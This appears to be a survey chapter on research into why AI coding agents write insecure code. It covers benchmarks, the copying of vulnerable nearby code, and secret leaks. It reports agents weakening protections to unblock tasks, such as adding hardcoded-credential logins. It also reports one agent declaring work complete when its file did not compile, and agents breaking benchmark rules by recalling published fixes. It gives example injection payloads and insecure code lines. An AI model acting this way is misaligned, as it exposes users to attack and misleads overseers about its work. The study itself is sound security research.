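Lack of knowledge is not the only reason models make these mistakes. *Many Repairs, One Direction* (Lu, Jayasundara et al., 2026) tested five small models on ten cryptographic choices, and the models chose the secure option 46% to 64% of the time. The researchers then built pairs of programs that differed in one choice, such as whether to use SHA-1 or the stronger SHA-256. They recorded each model's activations (the numbers it computes internally as it reads) and combined the differences in activations between the secure and insecure programs into one direction.

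Adding that direction to the activations while the model wrote new code raised the share of secure code by 5 to 15 percentage points, with no change to the prompt or the model's weights. This also helped with types of mistake that the researchers had left out when computing the direction. So these models had some usable information about which option was secure, but by default they often wrote the insecure one.

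### How nearby code changes the prediction

A model's prediction also depends on the context c, which includes the rest of the file. Careful programmers tend to be careful throughout a file, so a secure function makes it more likely that the next one is secure. Pearce and colleagues tested this with a web page that removes an email address from every mailing list in a database. The code can build the database command in two ways:

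```python
cursor.execute("DELETE FROM subscriptions WHERE email = '" + email + "'")
cursor.execute("DELETE FROM subscriptions WHERE email = %s", (email,))
```

The first line pastes the visitor's text into the command. This allows SQL injection: a visitor who types `x' OR '1'='1` changes the command's meaning, and the database deletes every subscription. The second line sends the address separately, so the database treats it only as data. Both lines remove an ordinary address correctly.

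The researchers kept the task the same and changed other parts of the file:

| Change to the file | Valid suggestions | Vulnerable |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 6 |
| Added a secure database function | 18 | 0 |
| Added a vulnerable database function | 18 | 17 |
| Asked in a comment for code written "in a secure manner" | 25 | 10 |
| Named a well-known programmer as the author | 25 | 4 |

The neighbouring function made far more difference than anything else. The other differences in the table are small enough to be chance. In 2021, Copilot completed files rather than following instructions, which may be why asking for secure code didn't help.

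*SoK* (2025) reports a conflicting result. Newer models shown a single example of patched code were no less likely to reproduce the vulnerability than those shown a single example of vulnerable code. One example in a prompt may have too little influence. It also poorly represents how an agent works, because an agent searches a whole project for code that does a similar job.

### How agents copy from a repository

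In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun and colleagues gave agents identical tasks in repositories that differed only in the security of related code. They measured how often agents wrote code that was both functional and secure when the related code was secure, when it was insecure and, where possible, when there was none. Vulnerabilities propagate when the rate with insecure related code is lower than either of the other two. Agents adopt secure patterns when the rate with secure related code is higher than the rate with none.

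The first experiment had 96 tasks, made from 24 web applications in four programming frameworks. Each agent had to write a new application in a folder beside up to five finished applications, which the new one didn't need. The researchers made secure and insecure versions of each finished application by adding or removing small patches, and checked that both versions passed their functional tests. They then attacked the new application.

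Insecure neighbours lowered the share of attempts that were both functional and secure by an average of 3.4 percentage points compared with no neighbours, with falls of 4.5 points for GLM 5.3 and 2.1 for Claude Opus 5. Secure neighbours raised it by an average of 4.4 points, and by 9.0 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Each agent made 288 attempts per condition, so 3.4 points is only about ten attempts, and chance could easily change one agent's score by that much. But all three agents scored lower with insecure neighbours and higher with secure ones, which makes the pattern more convincing. Five neighbours also had a larger effect than one when the prompt told agents to follow the existing style.

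The second experiment used real C and C++ projects, including the video software FFmpeg. The researchers removed a piece of code where programmers had once made a memory-safety mistake and asked the agent to write it again from a description. Similar code elsewhere in the project was secure in one version of the task and insecure in the other. The researchers tested each result with an input known to trigger the original vulnerability.

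The effect was much larger here. The share of attempts that compiled and survived the attack averaged 35.4 percentage points lower when the related code was insecure than when it was secure. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it fell from 91% to 42%. The researchers confirmed that their edits to the related code neither removed the original vulnerability nor created another way to trigger it.

However, the researchers tested only 20 pairs of tasks from five projects. They chose these tasks because similar code existed nearby. They also couldn't run the tasks without related code, so nobody can tell how much of the 35.4 points is harm from insecure code and how much is help from secure code. The only functional check was that the project compiled.

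In one pair of runs on OpenSC, a library for smart cards, GPT-5.6 Sol had to write code that copies a folder's path into a fixed-length array and adds two bytes for the file's number. It searched the project and found a function for another card that did the same thing. In the secure version of the project, that function checked the path's length before adding the two bytes and stopped with an error if the path was too long. The agent said it would copy the block of code "verbatim", including the check, and the attack failed. In the insecure version, the function lacked the check. The agent copied that code too, and the attack crashed the program. The agent worked in much the same way both times, so the security of the result depended on the code it found.

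Telling agents to follow the repository's structure and style strengthened the influence of existing code, whether secure or insecure. A team might reasonably give this instruction to keep its code consistent, without considering security. For GLM 5.3, the harm from insecure neighbouring applications doubled from 4.5 to 9.0 points, while secure neighbours helped more. In the C and C++ projects, the gap between secure and insecure code grew for all five agents tested, to between 39 and 55 points. Warnings about copying bugs narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

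Agents seem to copy particular insecure patterns from neighbours, rather than becoming careless in general because the neighbours suggest that the project has low standards. Sun and colleagues tested this using neighbours whose types of weakness couldn't occur in the new application. These made little consistent difference, even when the prompt told agents to follow the existing style. When the neighbours contained only one type of weakness, the other types changed little in the new application.

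GLM 5.3 and GPT-5.6 Sol both copied insecure nearby code, even though they may have seen the original code in training, since the C and C++ projects are public. In 64% of its attempts, GLM 5.3 wrote in its reasoning that it was recalling the original code. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to retrieve the original source in half of its attempts, but the researchers had disabled network access.

### What imitation predicts

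If imitation causes insecure code, a model should write it even without being rewarded for passing tests. The version of Copilot that Pearce and colleagues tested did write insecure code, and the training they describe taught it only to predict text and code. So test-passing rewards aren't necessary for a model to write insecure code, though they could make the problem worse.

If agents imitate their training data, they should also make insecure choices that save no effort. Writing SHA-1 takes as much work as writing SHA-256, and both pass a test that only checks whether the program produces a hash. Trying to pass quickly gives an agent no reason to prefer SHA-1, but training on thousands of old files that use it does. Reward training could still preserve this habit by accident, because it reinforces everything in a successful attempt.

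If agents imitate nearby code, their new code should also be more secure when that code is secure, and any flaws should be of the same type as those nearby. A preference for less work doesn't predict this as well, because an agent that leaves out protections to save effort could do so whether or not nearby code has the same flaw. Imitation also implies that fixing old vulnerabilities in a repository will make an agent's new code more secure, even without retraining the model.

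These predictions don't fully separate the two explanations, because copying is an easy way to finish a task. Code that already works in a project will usually compile and pass tests, so reinforcement learning may teach a model to copy more. Sun and colleagues tested only fully trained models. Measuring the reward's effect would require repeating their experiment on the same model before and after reinforcement learning. If the gap between secure and insecure repositories grew after training, the reward would be strengthening imitation rather than competing with it.

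Some behavior is hard to explain by imitation alone. Ordinary public code rarely detects a particular test and returns the expected answer, so a model that writes such code probably learned to do so some other way. Imitation also doesn't obviously explain why MiniMax-2.5's web-server code became easier to attack when the model could run tests.

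## How often working agent code is insecure

To measure how often working code is vulnerable, researchers need tasks with a known possible vulnerability, and tests that check whether the code works and whether it has that vulnerability. They can get these from old vulnerabilities in public software, because programmers who fix a vulnerability sometimes add a test that fails if it comes back.

### Turning a fixed vulnerability into a task

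In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) built SusVibes, a collection of 186 such tasks from 100 open-source Python projects. For each task, they found a commit (a saved set of changes) that fixed a vulnerability and went back to the version just before it, where the feature worked but was insecure. One agent deleted the feature from that version, and another wrote a request for it in the style of a GitHub issue, without mentioning security. The coding agent under test gets this request and the rest of the project, and writes the feature again. Hidden tests then check its code.

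The researchers kept a task only if its tests gave the right results on three versions of the project:

| Version of the project | Functional tests | Security tests |
|---|---|---|
| Feature deleted | Fail | Fail |
| Original, vulnerable feature | Pass | Fail |
| Fixed feature | Pass | Pass |

A test written for one fix may reject a different but equally secure one. Five engineers therefore reviewed the security tests. They found that 6.5% depended on how the original programmer had written the fix, and that another 44% might reject some secure alternatives. They revised these tests, and 186 of the 200 tasks remained after the review.

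One task is to write the code that restores a visitor's login session from a cookie. Sessions should expire after a set time. Gemini 2.5 Pro's version read the session's start time and maximum age but never used them to check whether the session had expired, so a stolen cookie would work indefinitely. A test that logs in and loads another page a second later can't detect this flaw.

Wu and colleagues used the same approach for the Last Secure Code Benchmark (LSCBench), but covered seven languages and made three tasks from each of 150 vulnerabilities. In the smallest task, the agent fills in the functions that contained the flaw. In the next, it writes whole files, and in the largest, it rebuilds much of the project, typically a few thousand lines. To exclude security tests that only search for certain words, the researchers pasted the lines of the real fix into the vulnerable code as comments,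 which doesn't change how the code runs, and rejected any task whose security tests then passed.

### The share of working code that is vulnerable

A developer who accepts code once its tests pass needs to know how often such code is vulnerable. The functional-and-secure rate doesn't answer this directly, because it also falls when an agent fails to finish the task. The answer is a conditional rate:

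vulnerable share of working code = 1 − (functional-and-secure rate ÷ functional pass rate)

On LSCBench, Qwen3.8-Max passed the functional tests on 402 of 450 tasks (89.3%) and both the functional and security tests on 99 (22.0%). So 303 of its 402 working solutions, or about 75%, were vulnerable.

| Model | Passed functional tests | Passed both | Working solutions that were vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|
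| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% | 25.1% | 72% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% | 72% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% | 22.0% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% | 21.3% | 76% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% | 18.0% | 76% |
| Kimi-K3 | 91.3% | 16.4% | 82% |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro passed both sets of tests less often than GLM-5.3, but only because it finished fewer tasks. The two models' working code was vulnerable equally often. Kimi-K3 finished the most tasks, and its working code was vulnerable most often.

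Each model tried each task once, so small differences mean little. Even if the 450 tasks were independent, chance could easily move a rate near 25% by four points either way. The tasks come in related groups of three, so the uncertainty is larger than that.

SusVibes gave similar results for older models. Claude 4 Sonnet, running in the SWE-agent framework, passed the functional tests on 57.0% of tasks and both the functional and security tests on 11.8%, so 79.3% of its working solutions were insecure. Zhao and colleagues tested 12 combinations of model and framework, and the vulnerable share of working solutions ranged from 59% to 86%. The SusVibes prompts included a general reminder to follow good security practice, whereas the prompts in the main LSCBench runs didn't mention security.

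Lack of knowledge can't explain all of these failures. Claude Fable 5 avoided 57 of the 150 LSCBench vulnerabilities in at least one of the three tasks built from each, but only 18 in all three. It evidently could write secure code for the other 39 but didn't reliably do it, though a few of those failures were probably in functionality rather than security. The models also succeeded on different tasks. At least one of the six passed both sets of tests on 198 tasks, or 44%, compared with 113 for the best single model.

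### Which weaknesses agents avoid

The results varied far more between types of weakness than between models. Combining all six models, Wu and colleagues found:

| Type of weakness | What the code has to do | Passed both | Working solutions that were vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory safety | Stay within the memory it has allocated | 34.3% | 56% |
| Path and file handling | Keep file names inside the intended folder | 24.3% | 73% |
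| Injection | Stop a user's text from becoming a command | 23.9% | 72% |
| Deserialisation | Refuse to build arbitrary objects from uploaded data | 19.0% | 80% |
| Access control | Check who may do what | 18.3% | 80% |
| Input validation and limits | Reject malformed or excessive input | 14.6% | 83% |
| Server-side request forgery | Refuse to fetch things the user shouldn't reach | 2.4% | 97% |
| Information exposure | Withhold sensitive data | 0.7% | 99% |

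In the last row, 0.7% is a single success in 144 attempts.

One LSCBench task, from the image library libheif, illustrates why agents do best on memory safety. The code has to follow a list of references that may be empty. Five of the six models handled the empty list, which avoided the original vulnerability. One of them, Qwen3.8-Max, never discussed the danger in its transcript but wrote a loop that stops when the list runs out, as a careful programmer would for any list. The sixth, GPT-5.6-Sol, left out the check, and its program crashed on malformed images.

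An agent can also create a vulnerability by following good practice, such as matching the surrounding code. Another task asked for a nine-line structure to hold a key and its password in syft, a tool that lists the components of a piece of software. Syft includes its settings in its reports, and labels on each field control whether that field appears. All six models labelled the password like the neighbouring fields, so it appeared in reports that users publish. Claude Fable 5 checked that the new settings appeared in the report and treated this as correct. No model noted in its transcript that the value was a password.

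### Whether secure code took more work

In the syft task, the secure version differs from the insecure one only in two labels, so saving effort is a poor explanation for the mistake. The same is true of a task that involved running a system command to attach a disk. Four models passed the command's arguments as a list, which is safe. Qwen3.8-Max and Kimi-K3 joined them into one string for the shell, which let an attacker add commands. Both versions take about the same amount of work and pass the same functional tests. Claude Fable 5 wrote in its transcript that it had used a list to prevent injection.

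On LSCBench, most models' working solutions took about as many turns whether or not they were secure, where a turn is one step of the agent's work. The exceptions were Qwen3.8-Max and GLM-5.3, whose secure solutions to the largest tasks took markedly more. If agents wrote insecure code mainly because they stopped too early, secure solutions should take more turns for most models. Claude Fable 5 used the fewest turns of any model and had the highest rate of solutions that were both functional and secure, while Qwen3.8-Max, GLM-5.3 and Kimi-K3 used about twice as many turns. Turns are a crude measure of effort, because harder tasks take more of them and a safer function call may add a few characters without adding a turn.

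The YAML import task shows why more work may not help. Kimi-K3 spent 27 turns on it and wrote 33 checks of its own, but none of them used hostile data. Its code used an unsafe default of the SnakeYAML library, which the hidden attacks exploited to create files on the server. Qwen3.8-Max and GLM-5.3 used the same default and failed the same tests.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro spent only 9 turns on the same task. When its build failed for lack of network access, it reread its own file, reported that the work was complete and stopped. The file didn't compile because it called a method that doesn't exist. It also contained the unsafe YAML call. Giving up on the build was a shortcut, but the YAML call probably wasn't, since Kimi-K3 made the same mistake after much more work.

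Wu and colleagues' audit of 120 failed attempts suggests that different models fail for different reasons. GLM-5.3's failures look most like insecure shortcuts. When a specification was ambiguous or a component was complex, it tended to allow everything by default, and it sometimes declared checks it never called. GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Fable 5 often reproduced a project's original code from memory, including the vulnerability. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had gaps in basic defensive programming. Most of Qwen3.8-Max's failures were programs that hung or ran too slowly.

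The audit describes each model's typical failures but doesn't count how many had each cause, so it can't show which cause is most common. Wu and colleagues suggest that training agents to pass tests may be partly responsible, but they didn't compare models trained differently.

### Whether newer models write safer code

Veracode's *GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) found that the average pass rate on its security test had barely changed, from 55% in the first report to 56% in summer 2026. Veracode, which sells software for finding vulnerabilities, gives models 80 functions with part of the code missing and checks the results with its own static analyser.

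This average combines very different pass rates for the only four types of weakness the tasks cover. Across all the models Veracode has tested, the pass rate was 87% for choosing a cryptographic algorithm and 83% for SQL injection. It was only 15% for cross-site scripting, in which an attacker's text runs as code in another visitor's browser, and 12% for log injection. A model that always got the first two right and the last two wrong would score 50%, and six of the eleven newest models scored between 50% and 53%. So the flat average mostly shows that models haven't improved at preventing cross-site scripting and log injection. It provides little evidence about the many types of weakness that Veracode doesn't test.

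Some of those failures are also debatable. Text in a log is dangerous only if an attacker can control it, and a model that sees only one function may not be able to tell where the text came from. Veracode acknowledges this problem. Veracode also doesn't run functional tests, so its pass rate isn't the share of code that both works and is secure.

*Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) found more improvement. The researchers tested 32 models from seven families on CWEval, a benchmark of 119 short tasks covering 31 types of weakness. Each model wrote 100 programs per task, and the researchers ran functional and security tests on all of them. In every family, the newest flagship model wrote code that was both functional and secure more often than the oldest.

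Among OpenAI's models, the share of all programs that worked but were vulnerable fell from 30% for GPT-4o to 13% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Among Google's models, that share barely changed, ending at 28% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. But the functional pass rate of Google's models rose from 69% to 94% over the same period, so the vulnerable share of their working programs fell from roughly 44% to 30%.

CWEval is older than most of these models, so its tasks may have been in some models' training data, which would exaggerate the improvement. The study's results also match Veracode's on log injection, which almost every model still got wrong. Some newer models were worse in particular ways. When asked to search a text, earlier flagship models from three families looked for the user's exact words, but the newest ones treated the words as a regular expression, a search pattern that an attacker can design to take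 an extremely long time to run.

Santos de Moura and colleagues also observed that models take the shortest path that a language or prompt offers. In one kind of task, a program checks the signature on a login token and should accept only the expected signing algorithm. The Python library refuses to decode a token unless the programmer names an algorithm, and only 4% of working Python programs were vulnerable. Go code runs without restricting the algorithm, and 73% of working Go programs were vulnerable. Models that leave out security steps the code doesn't need to run would produce this gap. But so would models that imitate public code, because public Python code also has to name the algorithm.

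Results on SusVibes have also improved. Endor Labs, a security company, runs a leaderboard called *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* (2026), which tests new agents on an earlier, 200-task version of SusVibes. The table below gives three of its results, followed by later ones from Compagna's *OpenAI Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) and Haynes's *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less* (2026).

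| Agent and model | Date in 2026 | Passed functional tests | Passed both | Working solutions that were vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent, Claude Sonnet 4 | February | 55.3% | 7.8% | 86% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.5 | February | 68.7% | 8.4% | 88% |
| Cursor, GPT-5.5 | April | 84.9% | 24.0% | 72% |
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 70.9% | 23.5% | 67% |
| Claude Code, Claude Fable 5.1 | September | 87.2% | 37.4% | 57% |

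The newest agent's working code was vulnerable much less often than the oldest agent's. But the newest agent finished many more tasks, so it left working but vulnerable code on 49.8% of all tasks, compared with 47.5% for the oldest. Endor Labs planned to switch to the corrected SusVibes tasks, so the latest scores may not be exactly comparable with the earlier ones.

The same distinction applies to a July 2026 study by Ilya Kabanov of The Weather Report, who ran GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and two Gemini models on SusVibes and on CyberSecEval, an older benchmark of short pieces of code. The application security company Checkmarx paid for the study but said it did not design the tests or influence the conclusions, according to Lagonsin (2026) in *AI coding models make working code, not secure code*. Checkmarx's *Zombie CVEs* reports that on SusVibes the models passed the functional tests on 83%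 to 95% of tasks, and both the functional and security tests on 24% to 36%. Between 65% and 75% of the working solutions were vulnerable.

Requests to coding agents now produce working but insecure code more often, because insecure attempts that used to fail now work. Checkmarx concludes from this that AI-written code is becoming less safe. In the Claude family, the share of requests that produced working but insecure code rose from 38% to 63% in one generation. But a given piece of working code isn't more likely to be vulnerable than before. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, 78% to 86% of Claude 4 Sonnet's working solutions were vulnerable, depending on the framework.

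Kabanov's study also found cases where an agent named the exact defence the task needed in its planning notes, then wrote code without it. Lack of knowledge can't explain those cases. The agent may have dropped the defence to save work, or lost track of it while writing the code.

### How far these rates apply

These rates depend heavily on the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote working but vulnerable code on 13% of attempts at CWEval, 47% of SusVibes tasks and 64% of LSCBench tasks. BaxBench, a 2025 benchmark, has 392 tasks that each require a complete web back end (the part of a web application that runs on the server). Santos de Moura and colleagues report that the benchmark's attacks succeeded against around half of the programs that passed its functional tests, but the models tested were much older.

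Benchmark designers choose tasks for their security risk. Every SusVibes task asks for a feature that a human programmer once wrote insecurely, and Wu and colleagues favoured vulnerabilities whose fixes were long and spread over several files. Other code, such as a function that sorts a list or formats a date, may have no security requirement to break, so these results don't imply that three quarters of all working agent code is vulnerable.

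Ong and Vikati (2026) gave Claude Code and Codex a more ordinary task, building the same web application with logins, file uploads and administrator controls. They then ran 33 attack tests on the results. Both agents passed 92% to 96% of the tests when they used the FastAPI framework, and 73% to 75% when they used Next.js. About half of the difference came from protections that FastAPI supplies automatically.

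These scores look far better than those on SusVibes or LSCBench, partly because Ong and Vikati counted individual tests. An application that passes 95% of 33 tests still fails one or two of them, so it would count as insecure on LSCBench, which averages about seven security tests per task. Neither way of counting measures how much damage an attacker could do.

Security tests based on old vulnerabilities check mainly for the flaw that the original programmers fixed, so the true share of vulnerable code could be higher than the benchmarks report. Scoring mistakes can make the reported share too high or too low. Compagna (2026), in *Recall, not reasoning*, describes a solution that Endor Labs had counted as secure even though it failed the only security test, because the scoring program counted the failures without checking which tests had failed.

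Scores depend on the agent framework as well as the model. Compagna (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 passed both sets of tests on 19.0% of SusVibes tasks in Claude Code. It reached 29% in Cursor, according to Endor Labs.

Models may also have memorized the code they are supposed to write. Compagna's review confirmed 182 cases in which agents broke the benchmark's rules by recovering an existing fix. In 137 of them, the model reproduced the published fix from its training data. Some solutions copied long comments word for word or included CVE numbers that appeared nowhere in the task. After Endor Labs excluded such cases and corrected its scoring, the rate at which Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code produced code that was both functional and secure fell from 23.5% to 14.5%.

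An agent can look more secure because it remembers a fix, or less secure because it remembers the original vulnerable code, as in Wu and colleagues' audit. These effects may partly cancel out, but no study has measured the net effect. Security experts based the Java tasks in LSCBench on vulnerabilities in their own companies' code, which models are less likely to have seen, so these tasks provide a partial check. Agents passed both sets of tests on 17.8% of them, compared with about 22% of the tasks from public projects. Agents therefore write vulnerable code even when they probably have no original to remember, although the Java tasks also include more of the weaknesses that agents handle worst.

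## Inlined secrets and other shortcuts that unblock a task

In many of the failures on SusVibes and LSCBench, the agent left out a check, and no error message drew attention to the omission. But an agent can also be blocked by a protection that already exists, such as when a server rejects its login or a library rejects a certificate. The agent can then give the program the access it lacks, or it can take an insecure shortcut that weakens the protection.

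### Five errors and their quick fixes

| Shortcut | Error the agent meets | Quick fix | Secure fix | Resulting exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inlining a secret | A required key is not set | Write the key into the source code | Load it from protected storage, and ask the user to put it there | Anyone who can read the code or its history can use the key |
| Switching off certificate checks | "Certificate verify failed" | Accept every certificate | Trust the specific authority that signed the server's certificate | An attacker on the network can pose as the server |
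| Granting broad permissions | "Permission denied" | Open the file or database to everyone | Give one account the access it needs | Any account on the machine can change the file, or a stolen database login can delete everything |
| Allowing every web origin | The browser blocks a response | Accept requests from any website | List the application's own address | Other websites can read the server's responses through a visitor's browser |
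| Removing an authentication check | "401 Unauthorized" | Delete the check, or add a login that always works | Repair the login, or give the test a valid account | Anyone who finds the address can use the feature |

As with the shop's payment key, the quick fix has fewer ways to fail. Turning off a protection allows every action, so the agent doesn't have to work out which accounts or web addresses need access, as it would for a secure fix that allows only the necessary actions.

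Certificate errors are common inside companies, whose internal servers often have certificates that a new machine doesn't recognise. In Python, the quick and secure fixes differ by one argument:

```python
requests.get(url, verify=False)
requests.get(url, verify="/etc/ssl/company-ca.pem")
```

The second line needs a file that the agent has to find or request.

On Linux, the command `chmod 777` gives a file's owner, its group and everyone else permission to read, write and execute the file. This fixes a "permission denied" error without the agent having to find out which account was refused.

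The web-origin error occurs when a page tries to read a response from a different origin, meaning a different combination of protocol, domain and port. Browsers normally block this, but a server can use a header to allow specific origins, a system called cross-origin resource sharing (CORS). Developers meet the error early, because a page on port 3000 and a server on port 8000 have different origins even on the same laptop. Setting the header to `*` allows every origin, but browsers don't accept `*` for requests that carry login cookies, so the page may fail again once users log in. The quick fix is then to copy each request's origin into the header and allow cookies. This lets a malicious page read a logged-in visitor's data, unless the cookies have their own restrictions.

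### Insecure steps in set-up work

Agents meet many of these errors while installing and configuring software. In *When Developer Aid Becomes Security Debt*, Kozak, Zilouchian Moghaddam and Sivaraman (2025) ran the open-source agent OpenHands with five models on *SetupBench* (Arora and colleagues, 2025), a set of 93 tasks such as resolving dependencies and configuring databases. They had GPT-4o label each of the 12,462 recorded actions as secure or insecure. It labeled 228 (1.8%) as insecure, and these came from 94 of the 455 recorded attempts (21%).

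| Model | Actions per trajectory | Insecure actions | Trajectories with an insecure action |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 19 | 1.9% | 16% |
| GPT-4.1 | 25 | 0.9% | 17% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 15 | 3.1% | 20% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35 | 1.9% | 23% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 42 | 1.9% | 27% |

All five models are now old. Claude 4 Sonnet had the most trajectories with an insecure action, but its individual actions were insecure about as often as GPT-4o's. It took more than twice as many actions per task, so it had more chances to do something insecure.

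To measure the detector's accuracy, human experts labelled 500 actions and found 18 insecure ones. The detector flagged 11 of the 18 and nothing else. Its precision (the share of flagged actions that were insecure) was 100%, and its recall (the share of insecure actions that it flagged) was 61%. The researchers had tuned the detector on the same 500 actions, so it probably does worse on new ones. Eleven flags are also too few to measure precision well, since a detector with 90% precision would still get 11 in a row right almost a third of the time.

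If the detector's recall was 61% throughout, the agents took about 370 insecure actions rather than 228. However, most of the actions it missed were debatable, such as a loose setting in a test environment.

About two thirds of the flagged actions exposed sensitive information, for example by putting a password in a command. Few flagged actions switched off a protection (4 of 73 for Claude 4 Sonnet). In one published example, the agent set the remote-login program SSH to skip its check of the server's identity, which is close to switching off a certificate check. But the agent was connecting to an address on its own machine, so a network attacker had little to intercept.

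Some of the examples don't look like reactions to an error. One command created a log file and immediately let every account write to it, apparently before any program had failed to do so. Another created a MySQL user with full control of a database and let that user connect from any computer. The user was called "benchmark_user", so the task may have dictated some of those details.

### Whether the shortcuts helped

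Kozak and colleagues found that all five models succeeded less often in trajectories with insecure actions, the opposite of what we would expect if insecure shortcuts helped agents finish. The gap was largest for GPT-4.1, which completed 55.3% of tasks when it took no insecure action and 31.2% when it took at least one. But the second figure is based on 5 successes in only 16 trajectories, and three more would have raised it to 50%.

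Task difficulty could explain the result. Harder tasks produce more errors, take more steps and fail more often, and the extra steps give the agent more opportunities to act insecurely. If every action had a 1% chance of being insecure, 14% of 15-step trajectories and 45% of 60-step trajectories would contain at least one insecure action. Longer trajectories would therefore contain more insecure actions even if those actions had no effect on success.

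The comparison between models supports this explanation. Claude 4 Sonnet completed the most tasks and also had the most trajectories with an insecure action, so insecure actions weren't associated with failure in that comparison. The best check would be to compare trajectories of similar length on the same task, but Kozak and colleagues don't report this. Their result is compatible with shortcuts helping blocked agents, because an agent that took a shortcut and failed might have failed sooner without it.

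The researchers also asked each model to choose again at the flagged actions, after either a security reminder or an explanation of what was wrong. The new action was secure 52% of the time for Claude 4 Sonnet and 97% of the time for GPT-4.1, so the models could often think of something more secure. But the researchers didn't continue the task from there, so the secure action may not have worked.

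### Secrets in public commits

People leaked secrets in large numbers long before they had coding agents. Meli, McNiece and Reaves (2019), in *How Bad Can It Git?*, watched new public commits on GitHub for almost six months and searched a snapshot of 13% of its open-source repositories. They found 201,642 different secrets in more than 100,000 repositories, including 213 Stripe keys like the one in the shop example. The total is a minimum, because they looked only for 19 kinds of key with a recognisable format and ignored passwords. After checking a sample by hand, they estimated that 89% of the secrets were sensitive.

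One main cause of the leaks was people writing keys directly into source code. After 16 days, 81% of the secrets the researchers tracked were still there. None of the owners who removed a secret but kept the repository had erased it from the history. Experience made little difference, at least as measured by activity on GitHub. Some people also misunderstood .gitignore, which lists files for Git to leave out, and the researchers found 58 secrets written in .gitignore files themselves.

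*The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), by the security company GitGuardian, reports that 3.2% of commits co-authored by Claude Code in 2025 leaked a secret, compared with 1.5% of all public commits. These percentages are probably secrets per 100 commits, since GitGuardian counted 28.65 million new secrets in 1.94 billion commits, which is 1.5 per 100. A single commit with ten keys would then count ten times.

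The yearly figure is also higher than any of GitGuardian's monthly figures for Claude Code, which peaked in August at 31 secrets per 1,000 commits, or 3.1%. A yearly average can't be higher than the highest month, so the two must count leaks or commits differently.

By December, the monthly rate had fallen to 13 per 1,000, about the same as for people. GitGuardian suggests that the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in late September helped, though the rate had apparently begun to fall before then. The users must have changed too, because labelled Claude Code commits rose from 22 in January to 2.16 million in December.

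Commit size could explain much of the difference in leak rates. From April, Claude Code's commits had about twice as many lines as people's, so twice as many secrets per commit would mean about the same number per line. GitGuardian reports that commit sizes had evened out by the end of the year, when the leak rates also converged, although elsewhere it describes Claude Code's commits as still larger. Leaking more secrets does more harm, but a higher rate per commit doesn't show that an agent is more inclined than a person to inline a secret.

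The two groups also differ in who they are and what they build. GitGuardian points out in its press release that AI tools attract people without formal training, who may ignore warnings or tell the agent to include a key. Meli and colleagues' finding about experience is some evidence against this, but their data come from a time when people who couldn't program published very little software. Claude Code users may also build more applications that connect to outside services and so have more keys to leak. GitGuardian added 105 detectors in 2025, many for AI services, so it would be especially likely to notice leaks from such projects.

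The way GitGuardian labeled commits is another weakness. It attributed a commit to Claude Code if a line in the commit message named the tool as co-author. If someone deletes that line, the commit counts as human, which makes the two groups look more alike than they are. The label also doesn't show who typed the secret, since a person could have pasted a key into a file before asking the agent to commit everything. GitGuardian warns against blaming the tool alone, because developers decide what to publish.

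GitGuardian sells secret detection, so it benefits when leaks look alarming. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) describes the previous year's total as a vendor's measurement rather than a census, because it depends on which secrets the detectors cover and how they treat duplicates. This affects the comparison less than the total, since the same detectors scanned both groups.

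Even a fair comparison wouldn't show that obstacles cause leaks. GitGuardian found 24,008 different secrets in configuration files for the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting language models to other tools. Popular set-up guides for these tools show the key written straight into the file, so an agent that follows one inlines a secret without meeting any error.

### What reaches deployed applications

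Deng, Fan and Meng (2026), in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, found 9,041 open-source applications in which Claude Code or Lovable, a service that builds web applications from descriptions, had written at least 90% of the code. They audited 200 that were live on the web. AI agents searched for vulnerabilities, and two researchers checked the candidates by hand. They confirmed 1,186 vulnerabilities, and 182 of the 200 applications had at least one.

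The researchers judged how each vulnerability arose from the code, its comments and its history:

| Origin of the vulnerability | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The agent broke a security rule that nobody had stated | 658 | 55.5% |
| The agent designed the feature for a demonstration | 174 | 14.7% |
| The agent added a protection in one place but not everywhere | 110 | 9.3% |
| The agent weakened a protection while fixing an error | 100 | 8.4% |
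| The agent left a necessary step to the user | 72 | 6.1% |
| The agent never finished temporary code | 50 | 4.2% |
| The user asked for something insecure, or the agent relied on an invented fact | 22 | 1.9% |

The 100 vulnerabilities that agents introduced while fixing errors most closely match the shortcuts above. The researchers rated 77% of them high or critical severity. In one application, the agent had trouble with the authentication service Supabase and added a second login route with hardcoded credentials. Agents also relaxed security checks when they hit CORS errors.

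By this count, about one vulnerability in twelve came from unblocking a task, and far more came from rules nobody had stated. The true share could be higher, because a shortcut that left no comment or revealing commit would look like an omission. The categories also overlap. One application logged users in without checking their passwords, and a comment explained that the database had no password field yet. The researchers classed this as unfinished temporary code, but the missing field was also an obstacle.

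Deng and colleagues then recreated the situations behind 70 of the vulnerabilities. They restored each project to its earlier state, asked an agent for the same functionality, and checked whether the vulnerability came back. They ran each task three times in each of eight set-ups, four of which appear here:

| Set-up | Vulnerabilities from fixing an error | Vulnerabilities from unstated rules | All vulnerabilities |
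|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Terra with a short request | 48% | 24% | 26% |
| Added a set of security instructions | 26% | 9% | 12% |
| Asked for code "ready for production" | 26% | 6% | 11% |
| Added detailed technical instructions | 56% | 36% | 46% |

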